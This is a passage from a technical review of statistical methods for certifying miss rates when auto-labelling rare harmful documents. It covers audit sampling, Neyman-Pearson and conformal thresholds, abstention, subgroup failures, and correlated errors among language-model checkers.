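The proof assumes that auditors can choose each document based on the previous ones and can read all the escalated documents, but have no reliable knowledge of where misses occur. A team with such knowledge could manage with fewer checks, but the guarantee would then depend on that knowledge being right.

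The team must also choose its threshold before it sees the audit labels. If it wants to compare ten thresholds fixed in advance and get a separate bound for each, it can divide the 5% chance of failure among them. Each threshold then needs 51 clean checks instead of 29 for a 10% limit on the share of harmful documents among the auto-labels, and 528 instead of 299 for a 1% limit. With a single target, the team can avoid these extra checks by testing the thresholds in order, starting with the one that escalates the most documents and moving towards those that escalate fewer, until one fails. As in PAC labeling, lowering the threshold can only add misses, so the team chooses a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes by mistake.

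### Sampling some documents more heavily

Random checks find few misses because most auto-labels are correct. A team can instead check more of the documents it suspects are mislabelled. In stratified sampling, the team divides the pool into groups and decides how many documents to check in each. In importance sampling, which PAC labeling allows, the team gives each document its own probability of being checked. Both methods weight each error by the inverse of that document's probability of being checked, so a miss counts for more when its document was less likely to be checked.

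Suppose 90,000 of the auto-labelled documents come from websites with a bad record. The team spends 4,000 of its 5,000 checks on them and 1,000 on the other 900,000 documents. Each miss found in the suspect group then counts as 22.5 misses, and each miss found in the rest counts as 900.

If all 100 disguised documents are in the suspect group, the team will find four or five of them on average and will find none only 1% of the time, compared with 60% under even sampling. But if ten of the 100 are outside it, an audit has a 1% chance of finding one of those ten, which would add 900 to the estimate, nine times the true number of misses. Any one audit may therefore be far off, but the estimate is correct on average over many audits because the other 99% add nothing for those ten documents.

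Uneven sampling still gives a higher upper bound than even sampling when the team finds no misses. All the misses could be in the thinly sampled group, where 1,000 clean checks are consistent with misses in up to 3/1,000 of the 900,000 documents, or 2,700. Spreading the 5,000 checks evenly would have limited the total to 594. Uneven sampling therefore helps the team find misses when its suspicion is correct, but is a poor way to prove that few exist when that suspicion might be wrong.

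Combining separate bounds causes another loss, because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes, combining results from the rule of three compounds their pessimism. If the team divides the auto-labels into ten equal groups and finds no misses in 500 checks of each, the limit for each group is about 590 misses. The ten limits add up to 5,900, but the same 5,000 checks, treated as one sample, give a limit of only 594. The sum is higher because it assumes the worst case in every group at once. A team that samples all groups at the same rate should therefore calculate one bound for the whole pool and use the separate bounds only for questions about particular groups.

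### Stopping rules in legal and medical reviews

Lawyers and medical researchers have faced this problem for years. In a lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant document from a large collection. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a medical question. In both fields, software ranks the documents, and people read the most promising ones first and must decide when they have found enough.

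*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines "elusion" as the share of relevant documents among those nobody has read, which corresponds to the false omission rate. An elusion test measures this share on a random sample of the unread documents, so the audit of the 990,000 auto-labels is an elusion test. American lawyers long favoured a sample of 2,399 documents, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces to a calculation for 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. That margin is too wide for the running example, where only 0.1% of the pool is harmful even with no filter. With the exact bound, 2,399 checks that found nothing harmful would certify a recall of only 42%.

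Under a common rule called "accept on zero", the reviewers stop if the sample contains no relevant documents. Otherwise, they use the sample to retrain the software, continue reading, and test again later. Lewis and colleagues object that each new test is another opportunity to pass by luck. If every test has a 5% chance of passing an inadequate review, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of passing it at least once. This matters in practice because courts have punished parties for falling short of the search results they had promised.

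The same bias affects reviewers who set aside a random sample of relevant documents and stop as soon as they have found the target share of that sample. In an example by Lewis and colleagues, reviewers aim for 50% of the relevant documents and use a sample of ten. On average they stop after finding about 45%.

Lewis and colleagues correct this by calculating in advance how many of the sample documents reviewers must find before they stop. To guarantee 80% recall with 95% confidence, reviewers must find all 14 documents in a sample of 14, 28 in a sample of 30, or 135 in a sample of 158. The smallest sample often requires the most work, because reviewers may have to read a huge number of documents to find the last one in it. For one news category, the worst of 100 trial runs took 14 times as much work with a sample of 14 as with a sample of 30.

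A labelling team could use the same rule to decide how many documents to escalate. People would read the documents with the lowest confidence scores first and stop when they had found enough of the harmful documents in a random sample. In the running example, a sample of 14 harmful documents contains at least one disguised document 77% of the time, and people would then have to read far into the 990,000 confidently labelled documents to find it. With a sample of 158, they could stop within the first 10,000 documents about 97% of the time, but they would first have to read 158,000 randomly chosen documents to find those 158 harmful ones.

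Finding a relevant document by random sampling takes less reading in legal work because relevant documents are more common there. Lewis and colleagues describe categories that make up 1% or 3% of a collection as typical or even low for lawsuits. Their test data also included a category that made up 0.24%, for which finding each example at random required reading an average of 410 irrelevant documents.

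Some recent work on document review drops recall as the target. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) argues that rules for certifying recall ignore the effort this takes, and instead chooses when to stop by the expected value of the decision that the documents will inform. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, stop when the studies read so far contain enough information for a decision. On reviews of diagnostic tests, this greatly reduced the reading and usually led to the same conclusion as the full evidence. This approach suits medical reviews, where a missed study often agrees with the ones already found. Disguised harmful documents, however, differ from those that people find easily, so a team cannot assume that the harmful documents it has found represent the rest.

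### Harmful examples found by searching

A team cannot measure the miss rate using only harmful documents that the labelling process caught. Random sampling turns up few harmful documents, so a team might instead draw its 299 examples from the 900 that people found after escalation. It would count no misses, because the process had caught every one of those documents. The exact bound would then seem to show a miss rate below 1%, when the true rate is 10%.

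Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels from the escalated documents alone can never give a useful limit on the misses, however many of those documents the team reads. If every unread document in the pool were harmful, the team's evidence would be the same. A limit that is valid for every possible pool must therefore allow for all 990,000 unread documents being harmful.

Examples found by keyword search or active learning can also give a misleading miss rate. Keyword searches find harmful documents that contain the chosen words, and a labelling model probably recognises most of those too. A disguised document may contain none of the words. Active learning often selects documents that the model is unsure about, so it rarely picks a disguised one. With either method, the miss rate among the examples found can be much lower than in the whole category, or higher if, for instance, active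 learning collects mainly difficult cases.

Examples written by a language model or another generator are no better as evidence. They show how the labeller handles the harmful text that the generator produces, which may differ from the kinds in the pool. Wu, Han and Yuan (2026), in *VAE-Inf*, point out that a scarcity of real examples limits how faithful synthetic ones can be. Their classifier learns mainly from the common class and treats large deviations from it as signs of the rare one. They set its threshold on examples of the common class, so its error guarantee limits the false alarm rate but not the miss rate.

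These examples are still valuable for training. A classifier trained on several hundred harmful documents will usually find more harmful documents than one trained on only the handful in a random sample. The team just needs a separate random sample to measure the result. The team can use a searched sample for a bound only if every harmful document had a known, nonzero chance of selection, so that each example can be weighted by the inverse of that chance. A keyword search never selects documents that lack the keywords, and weighting the selected documents can't correct for the missing ones.

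## Guarantees for the harmful category on its own

A team that has a random sample of harmful documents can set its threshold by the miss rate, the share of harmful documents that the model labels harmless, so that harmless documents can't lower the measured error. Statisticians developed such methods for problems like cancer diagnosis, where one type of error is much worse than the other. Two papers from September and October 2026 use two thresholds, and the model gives no label to documents that score between them, so people can decide.

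### Neyman-Pearson classification

A Neyman-Pearson classifier keeps the more serious error within a fixed limit *α* and makes the other error as small as possible. For harmful documents, this means

minimise the false alarm rate, subject to miss rate ≤ *α*

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives a rule for setting the threshold for any model that produces a score. Suppose a higher score means a document looks more harmless, and the model labels a document harmless if its score is above the threshold.

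1. Set aside *n* harmful examples that the model has not trained on.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, where *k* is the smallest number that satisfies

Σ C(*n*, *j*) (1 − *α*)ʲ *α*ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ *δ*, summed over *j* = *k*, …, *n*

The left side is an upper limit on the probability that the true miss rate exceeds *α*. Let *q* be the score below which a share 1 − *α* of all harmful documents fall. The miss rate exceeds *α* only if the threshold is below *q*, and then at least *k* of the *n* examples must have scores below *q*. Each example has a score below *q* with probability 1 − *α*, so the binomial distribution gives the probability that at least *k* do. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores raise the false alarm rate.

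With 100 harmful examples, a limit of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, *k* is 96, so only four examples may score above the threshold. Relying on the measured miss rate would allow ten. Tong and colleagues tested that simpler approach on 1,000 artificial datasets with a limit of 5%, and the true error exceeded the limit in about half of them. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

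The strictest threshold the rule can choose is the highest score among the examples. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that if this threshold cannot meet the required failure probability, no other can. The condition is (1 − *α*)ⁿ ≤ *δ*. For a 10% limit, this requires the 29 harmful examples from the previous section. Tong and colleagues set both *α* and *δ* to 5% by default, which requires 59. Their algorithm uses half of the harmful examples to set the threshold and the other half for training, so the team needs 118 in total unless its labeller is already trained.

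Some categories have several levels of severity. The software package *HNPclassifier* (2026) applies the same kind of rule to ordered classes, choosing thresholds one after another to limit how often it assigns an example to a less severe class than the true one.

Plain Neyman-Pearson classification sets no limit on false alarms. In the running example, catching 95% of the harmful documents means treating the 505,000 lowest-scoring documents as suspect. A classifier that labelled them all harmful would have a false alarm rate of about 50%. The team could send them to people instead, but coverage would fall to 49.5%.

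### Separate thresholds for predicted classes

Vishwakarma and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class in their 2023 experiments, but these thresholds do not guarantee an error rate for each true class. The true class of an unlabelled document is unknown, so the system has to use the threshold for the class that the model predicts. The threshold for "harmless" therefore limits the errors among documents that the model labels harmless, but not the share of harmful documents that the model misses.

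In the running example, the 100 mistakes are an error of only 0.0101% among the documents called harmless, but a miss rate of 10%. The two rates are related by

miss rate = error among documents called harmless × (documents called harmless / harmful documents)

The ratio in brackets is 990 here, so even a threshold that kept the error among "harmless" labels to 0.1% would allow the model to miss 99% of the harmful category.

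A limit for each true class has the opposite weakness. Suppose the team labelled all 10,000 low-scoring documents harmful without asking anyone.

| | People label the 10,000 | The machine labels them all harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among documents labelled harmless | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Errors among documents labelled harmful | 0% | 91% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 0.9% |

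The fully automatic version meets a 10% limit on the miss rate and a 1% limit on the false alarm rate, even though 91% of its flags are wrong. A method that minimises human work under those two limits would select it. A team that wants reliable flags therefore needs either a much lower limit on the false alarm rate or people to check every flag.

### Abstention with a limit for each class

The problem that Kalan and colleagues address is to

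minimise P(abstain), subject to miss rate ≤ *α*₁ and false alarm rate ≤ *α*₀

The method learns two regions. One must contain all but a share *α*₁ of the harmful documents, and the other all but a share *α*₀ of the harmless ones. A document that lies in only one region gets that region's label, and the classifier abstains where the regions overlap. If both regions come from a single score, the classifier labels documents above an upper threshold harmless and documents below a lower one harmful, and people can label those in between.

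The main theorem allows each error to exceed its limit by a slack *ε*. With high probability, the error in a class is at most *α* + *ε*, where

*ε* = *C* × √[(*d* × (1 + ln *n*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*]

Here *n* is the number of labelled examples of that class, *d* measures how flexible the models are, and *C* is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. For one threshold on a fixed score, *d* is 1. If *C* were also 1 and *δ* were 5%, the slack would be 50 percentage points with 29 harmful examples and 10 points with all 1,000 harmful documents in the running example. The order-statistic rule gives much tighter limits because it sets one threshold on a fixed score and uses exact probabilities, while the theorem has to cover any pair of regions the training might produce.

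Some slack is unavoidable for a deterministic rule. Kalan and colleagues construct a case in which any such rule that keeps both errors strictly below their limits must abstain on everything, while a rule that exactly meets the limits never abstains. They also offer a randomised version without slack. With probability *α* / (*α* + *ε*), it uses the learned region for the harmful class, and otherwise it treats every document as possibly harmful and so labels nothing harmless. With a limit *α* of 5% and a slack *ε* of 10 points, it would use the learned region only a third of the time. The limit holds only on average over this random choice, and the miss rate can still reach 15% when the rule uses the learned region.

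The amount of abstention also depends on the total number of labelled examples. Its excess over the minimum shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in general.

In the experiments, both limits were 5%. The table compares Lei's 2014 method, which sets thresholds on estimated class probabilities, with the version of the new method that usually abstained least. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

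| Data | Abstention, Lei's method | Abstention, new method | Errors in the two classes, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spine measurements | 35.05% | 25.91% | 4.67% and 5.40% |
| Telescope signals | 59.66% | 43.32% | 4.18% and 4.93% |
| Brain signals | 22.93% | 0.77% | 5.05% and 4.50% |
| Vowel sounds | 56.06% | 44.82% | 5.51% and 4.79% |
| Motor faults | 28.33% | 1.66% | 4.37% and 5.43% |
| Artificial data | 60.38% | 44.15% | 5.12% and 4.79% |

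The new method abstained less on all six datasets, but on five of them the error in one class was slightly above 5%, which the slack in the theorem allows. These tests give little evidence about rare categories, because the smaller class made up about a third of the spine and telescope data, and the two classes were equally common in the motor and artificial data.

### Neyman-Pearson classification with indecisions

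Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, also minimise the share of undecided cases under two limits, but they count errors only among the documents that the model labels. For the harmful class, they limit

harmful documents the model labels harmless / harmful documents the model labels at all

They argue that a model could otherwise achieve a low error by rarely deciding. This selective miss rate is never lower than the miss rate in the finished dataset if people label the undecided documents correctly. In the running example, the selective miss rate is 100% and the miss rate in the finished dataset is 10%.

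The rule compares a score fixed in advance with two thresholds and leaves cases that fall between them undecided. If the distribution of each class were known, the best score would be how common a document's features are among harmless documents divided by how common they are among harmful ones. Rava and Gang prove that no other kind of rule would leave fewer cases undecided under the same limits.

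In practice, the method sets the thresholds from a sample of each class:

1. For every possible pair of thresholds, count the wrong labels *e* and the right labels *k* within each true class.
2. Calculate how much better these counts fit error rates below the limit than an error rate equal to it.
3. Keep the pairs for which this evidence exceeds a critical value in both classes.
4. Combine the pairs that pass by taking the highest lower threshold and the lowest upper one. If the two cross, use the upper threshold for both.

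The evidence in the second step is the average, over all rates *r* from 0 to *α*, of

(*r* / *α*)ᵉ × ((1 − *r*) / (1 − *α*))ᵏ

The theorem states that both selective error rates are within their limits with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The method needs no correction for the number of pairs it tests, which may be many thousands. Within each class, Rava and Gang compare all the pairs that break the limit with one random sequence of right and wrong labels, whose error rate is exactly *α*. If any of these pairs passes, the sequence must also pass at some point. They calculate the exact probability of the sequence passing and use it to set the critical value.

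The simulations set both limits at 10% and *δ* at 5%. In one, the scores of the two classes followed bell curves two standard deviations apart, and the method set its thresholds using 500 examples of each class. It left 42.2% of cases undecided on average, compared with 19.4% for the best possible rule. When the curves were three standard deviations apart, it left 1.7% undecided, and the best rule left none.

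A method by Ndaoud and colleagues checks only whether the measured errors are within the limits. It left fewer cases undecided than the new method, but it broke at least one limit in 49.5% to 77.3% of runs, depending on the separation. The new method broke a limit in at most 0.50% of runs, well below the permitted 5%, so it is more cautious than necessary.

Strict limits quickly reduce coverage on real data. Rava and Gang predicted credit-card defaults among 30,000 clients, 22% of whom had defaulted, and used 10,000 of the 30,000 to set the thresholds.

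| Limit on both error rates | Undecided cases |
|---|---|
| 30% | 13.5% |
| 25% | 36.8% |
| 20% | 58.7% |
| 15% | 87.6% |
| 10% | 99.94% |
| 5% | 100% |

A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain these results, since the sample contained about 2,200 defaulters. The model probably couldn't separate defaulters from non-defaulters well enough. The method left 64.0% undecided at a limit of 25% and 95.8% at 20% when predicting reoffending from a Florida county's records.

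When a class has too few examples, the method leaves everything undecided. With the default settings, it needs at least 35 examples of each class for a 10% limit and 366 for a 1% limit, slightly more than the order-statistic rule needs, because the two classes share the 5% chance of failure. With exactly 35 harmful examples, the model must label all of them correctly to meet the 10% limit. In the running example, a random sample of 35 harmful documents would include at least one disguised document 97% of the time, so the whole pool would almost always go to people. This adds human labelling work but doesn't weaken the guarantee, whereas a shortage of harmful examples loosens the limit on the miss rate in the theorem of Kalan and colleagues.

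### Conformal methods for classes and groups

Conformal prediction gives each document a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. The class-conditional version uses a separate validation sample for each true class. It removes the label "harmful" from a document's set only if

(1 + number of harmful examples that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *n* is the number of harmful examples and a higher score again means a more harmless appearance. The method treats the label "harmless" in the same way, and documents that keep both labels go to people. The chance of wrongly removing "harmful" from a new harmful document is at most *α*, on average over validation samples.

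With a 10% limit on the miss rate, the method needs only nine harmful examples to start labelling documents harmless. This is far fewer than 29 because the guarantee holds only on average. When the threshold comes from nine examples, the true miss rate can exceed 10% with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%, by the order-statistic formula.

Rava and Gang point out that these guarantees do not limit the error rate among documents that receive a single label. Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmful documents keep both labels and go to people, and the model labels the other 100 and gets 50 wrong. The sets omit the correct label for only 5% of the harmful documents, but the model mislabels half of the harmful documents it labels.

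In a group version of Conformal Labeling, Huang and colleagues divide both the validation sample and the pool into groups and run the whole procedure separately in each. The average error among accepted labels then stays within the target in every group. In a test with a 10% target, this version kept the error below the target on three MMLU subjects, including machine learning, where the ordinary method had exceeded it.

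This works for subjects because the team knows the subject of every question before labelling starts. It could also work for languages or websites, but not for the harmful category, because a team that knew which documents were harmful would not need to label them. The team could divide the pool by predicted label, but that only limits the errors among documents predicted to be harmless. Most documents in a known group, such as one website, may also be harmless, so the group's error rate can be low even when its miss rate is high.

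### Changes in prevalence and in appearance

The miss rate depends only on how the scores of harmful documents are distributed, so changing the number of harmful or harmless documents does not affect it. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with two overlapping bell curves. The Neyman-Pearson threshold keeps the serious error at 5% whatever the proportions of the two classes. The threshold that minimises the total error moves with the proportions, and it gives a serious error of 25.7% when the less important class is twice as common as the other.

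The difference is far larger for a rare category. If the class to protect made up 0.1% of the data in the same example, the threshold with the lowest total error would miss 99.3% of that class. The Neyman-Pearson threshold would still miss 5%, but it would wrongly flag 36% of the other class.

Rava and Gang prove that their guarantee also holds under such changes, as long as the documents within each class keep the same distribution. Suppose a later pool of a million documents contained 10,000 harmful ones instead of 1,000, with the same mix of disguised and ordinary ones. The threshold in the running example would still miss 10% of them. But the number missed would rise from 100 to 1,000, and the error among documents called harmless from 0.01% to 0.1%. A limit on that error, set on the old pool, could therefore be exceeded on the new one.

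The protection fails if harmful documents start to look different. If half of them were disguised instead of a tenth, the same threshold would miss 50% of all harmful documents, even if prevalence stayed at 0.1%. Prevalence and appearance may well change together, since the spread of a new disguise can make harmful content more common while also changing the mix within the category. The team would then need fresh harmful examples, which online methods gather while they adjust the threshold.

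### What the guarantee costs in coverage

The threshold in the running example has a true miss rate of exactly 10%, but a team that wants to guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% has to choose a stricter threshold. Suppose the team has a random sample of 100 harmful documents, 90 ordinary and 10 disguised, and uses the order-statistic rule with a 5% chance of failure. As before, the disguised documents are spread evenly among the 990,000 confident labels.

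| Limit on the miss rate | Examples that may score above the threshold | Documents sent to people | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | about 820,000 | 18% |
| 10% | 4 | about 550,000 | 45% |
| 15% | 8 | about 190,000 | 81% |
| 20% | 13 | fewer than 10,000 | over 99% |

With a 20% limit, the rule can miss all ten disguised examples and three ordinary ones, so coverage stays above 99%. With a 10% limit, it can miss only four, so the threshold must be high enough to send the other six disguised examples to people. Because these look like ordinary harmless documents, more than half of the pool is sent to people too. The true miss rate at this threshold would be about 4.5%, less than half the limit. Finding the 100 examples would take about 100,000 more human labels.

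## When a random check finds systematic mistakes

Suppose the 1,000 harmful documents are of ten kinds, such as threats and fraud, with 100 documents of each. One labeller misses ten documents of every kind, and another misses all 100 documents of a single kind. Both have a miss rate of 10% and a dataset error of 0.01%. But a classifier trained on the first labeller's dataset gets nine correct labels for every wrong one in each kind, so it can probably still learn to recognise all ten. In the second dataset, every example of one kind is labelled "harmless", so the classifier can learn that documents of that kind are harmless.

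Missing the whole kind is a systematic mistake, because the labeller gives every example of that kind the same wrong label for the same reason. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes three types of label error. Errors are "completely at random" if every label is equally likely to be wrong, "at random" if the probability of error depends only on the true label, and "not at random" if it also depends on the content of the example. A systematic mistake is an extreme case of the third type, because the probability of error is close to 100% for one kind of content.

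Once a model has learned wrong labels, its predictions no longer reveal them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, studied image classifiers that had learned 99% to 100% of the wrong labels in their training data. Methods that rely on a model's predictions or features estimated the share of wrong labels at no more than 6% of its true value. Li and colleagues used gradients instead, which show how each example would change the model if training continued, and their estimates were 54% to 96% of the true value.

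It is less certain that concentrated errors always do more harm than scattered ones. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) used simple models on three small datasets to compare errors that were more common on difficult examples with about the same share of random errors. In 24 comparisons, the concentrated errors were never significantly more harmful, and in two they were significantly less harmful. But the simulation gave no example more than a 45% chance of a wrong label, so even the difficult examples kept mostly correct labels. This differs from a systematic mistake, which leaves a model no correct labels to learn from for the affected examples.

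### Five premises

The argument for relying on a random check is simple. A random sample contains every kind of document in roughly the same proportion as the pool. If the model always mislabels one kind, experts will find some of those mistakes, the measured error will rise, and the method will accept fewer labels. The argument needs five premises:

1. The sample is random. A team can ensure this, as long as experts label every document drawn. If they skip documents in languages they cannot read, the sample will contain no mistakes on those documents.
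2. The pool does not change after the team draws the sample.
3. The mistakes are frequent enough for the sample to contain some. A check of 5,000 auto-labels finds none of the 100 disguised documents 60% of the time.
4. The error rate that the guarantee limits responds to the mistakes. A 1% tolerance for dataset error allows the model to miss the whole harmful category.
5. The reference labels are right.

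All five can hold for a common mistake. Suppose a model wrongly flags all 50,000 medical pages in a pool of a million. A sample of 1,000 pages contains about 50 of them, so the measured error is about 5%. A method with a 1% tolerance will not accept all the labels.

Even then, the method may send far more pages to people than necessary. If the model is as confident about medical pages as about all others, raising the threshold sends the same proportion of each to people. The error rate among the remaining auto-labels stays at about 5%, so the method has to send about four fifths of the pool to people to bring the dataset error down to 1%. A person who read the 50 mistakes would quickly see what they had in common. The team could then send only the medical pages to experts and keep 95% of the auto-labels.

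### When the experts are wrong

In the running example, if the experts mistook the 100 disguised documents for harmless ones, they would agree with every auto-label. The measured error would be zero even if they read the whole pool.

Experts may also recognise only some of the missed documents. The team then counts only those as misses and leaves the others out of the harmful category. The table shows the miss rate the team would measure by checking the entire pool if the experts made no other mistakes.

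| Disguised documents that experts recognise | Measured miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 5.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 10% |

Experts can also make the opposite mistake. If they wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents, the full pool would yield 9,990 false "harmful" labels alongside the 1,000 true ones. Most of the false flags would fall on documents that the model had correctly labelled harmless, so the team would count them as the model's misses and measure a miss rate of 91% instead of 10%.

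Such errors would also make a threshold based on harmful examples almost useless. Of 100 documents that experts had flagged in a random sample, about 91 would be harmless, and nearly all of those would have high confidence scores. With a 10% limit on the miss rate, the order-statistic rule allows only four of these examples to score above the threshold, so people would have to label about 95% of the pool. The limit would probably still hold for the truly harmful documents, but selective labelling would save people almost no work.

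False flags are quick to correct because a random sample of 1,000 documents contains only about 11 flagged ones, which a second expert can reread in minutes. If that expert also wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, independently of the first, the expected number of false labels in the full pool falls from 9,990 to about 100. Harmful documents that the first expert missed are much harder to find, because they are among the other 989. Rereading either group doesn't help if both experts follow the same mistaken guideline.

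Expert errors can be concentrated in one kind of case. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) compared the labels of MURA, a public set of bone and joint X-rays, with a radiologist's later review. The original label was "abnormal" for 92% of the cases with fractures, but for only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. The researchers suspect that radiologists often leave out findings they consider unimportant. A safety team's experts might likewise pass over a kind of harm that their instructions barely mention.

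Errors like these can make a bad model look good. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) tested models with the same labelling errors in their training and validation data. The models appeared to perform well even with up to 25% of the labels wrong, because they were scored against the same errors they had learned.

### Failures in subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for unlabelled subgroups within a class on which a model may do much worse than it does on average. Their best-known example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A drain is the usual treatment, and 80% of the positive cases had one. The model was therefore worse at finding the untreated patients,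 who were in the most danger.

Abstention does not necessarily correct this. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers on five datasets, including one of toxic comments, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifiers abstained more. When the task was to compare pairs of sentences, abstaining on half of the data raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell, because the classifier's more confident predictions for that group were more often wrong.

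To check how much the confidence scores were responsible, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chooses them without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst groups, which contained a disproportionate number of confident mistakes.

Later work on toxic comments found the same problem. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a classifier on 160,000 online comments. The table shows the overall error and how many percentage points higher the error was for comments that mention a group than for comments that mention none.

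| Coverage | Overall error | Mentions white people | Mentions Muslims | Mentions women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | +19.9 | +9.3 | +3.6 |
| 90% | 2.41% | +13.1 | +2.2 | +2.0 |
| 80% | 1.26% | +13.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| 70% | 0.75% | +11.4 | +3.7 | +0.1 |

Abstention closed most of the gap for two of the groups but left a large gap for comments that mention white people, which made up 276 of the 20,000 test comments. Surana attributes the remaining gap to confident mistakes, which a confidence threshold cannot remove. The figures are imprecise because the groups are small, but they show how the overall error can be below 1% while the error is above 10% in a group that makes up about 1% of the data.

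The two studies disagree about one remedy, group DRO, a training method that gives extra weight to the groups on which a model does worst. Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy in every group after this training. Surana found that the error rose as the model abstained more, because its confidence no longer matched its correctness. Both used comments from the same source, so the difference may come from how they trained their models. Group DRO also requires group labels for the training data.

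The choice of confidence score also matters, but no score is best everywhere. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that classify photographs by comparing them with text descriptions. One dataset, Waterbirds, places birds on land or water backgrounds that may not match the species. At a target coverage of 80%, using the margin between the two highest outputs left coverage in the least accepted group 13 to 22 percentage points below the average, compared with 4 to 6 points when using the highest output alone. On a second dataset, using the highest output raised the error in the worst group by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

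High automatic coverage of a group is a problem when many of the labels are wrong. Low coverage of a difficult group is not a concern, because people then label more of it. Large gaps between groups also don't appear everywhere. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict students' answers abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for every gender category, although they abstained more often for older students than for younger ones.

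### Second models that make the same mistakes

A second language model is a cheaper checker than a human expert, but it may miss the same documents as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

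With only two labels, two models that are both wrong always agree. The important figure for harmful documents is therefore how often both models are wrong about the same document. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors among nine models from seven families, which judged how one sentence relates to another. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

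Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of two models. With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.391, the nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the equivalent above 2.6 votes.

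The same correlation would greatly weaken a second checker in the running example. Suppose the checker also misses 10% of the harmful documents. If its errors were independent of the labeller's, it would catch 90 of the labeller's 100 misses. The share of harmful documents that both miss is

*p*² + *φ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the miss rate of each. With *p* = 10% and *φ* = 0.391, this is 4.5%, so the checker would catch only about 55. It might catch far fewer if the disguise works on most language models.

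Majority votes among models do not solve the problem of systematic mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Changing the type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model. Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model carried only as much information as one to two independent ratings.

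*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. However, even a low overlap can be higher than chance. If overlap means the errors two models share divided by all the errors either makes, two independent models that are each wrong 20% of the time would overlap by only 11%.

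Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the different model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the different model being a better reviewer rather than from combining the two models.

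A second model is therefore useful for finding mistakes but a poor substitute for experts for measuring the error rate. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. If a strong model labelled the validation sample, the team would similarly underestimate the errors of a weaker labeller.

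### Finding the pattern

Slice discovery is the search for groups of similar examples on which a model does badly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three methods. In the first, experts list the important subgroups beforehand and label them in the test data, but they may leave one out. In the second, experts look for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing chest drains. The third method clusters the examples automatically by the model's internal features and compares error rates between the clusters.

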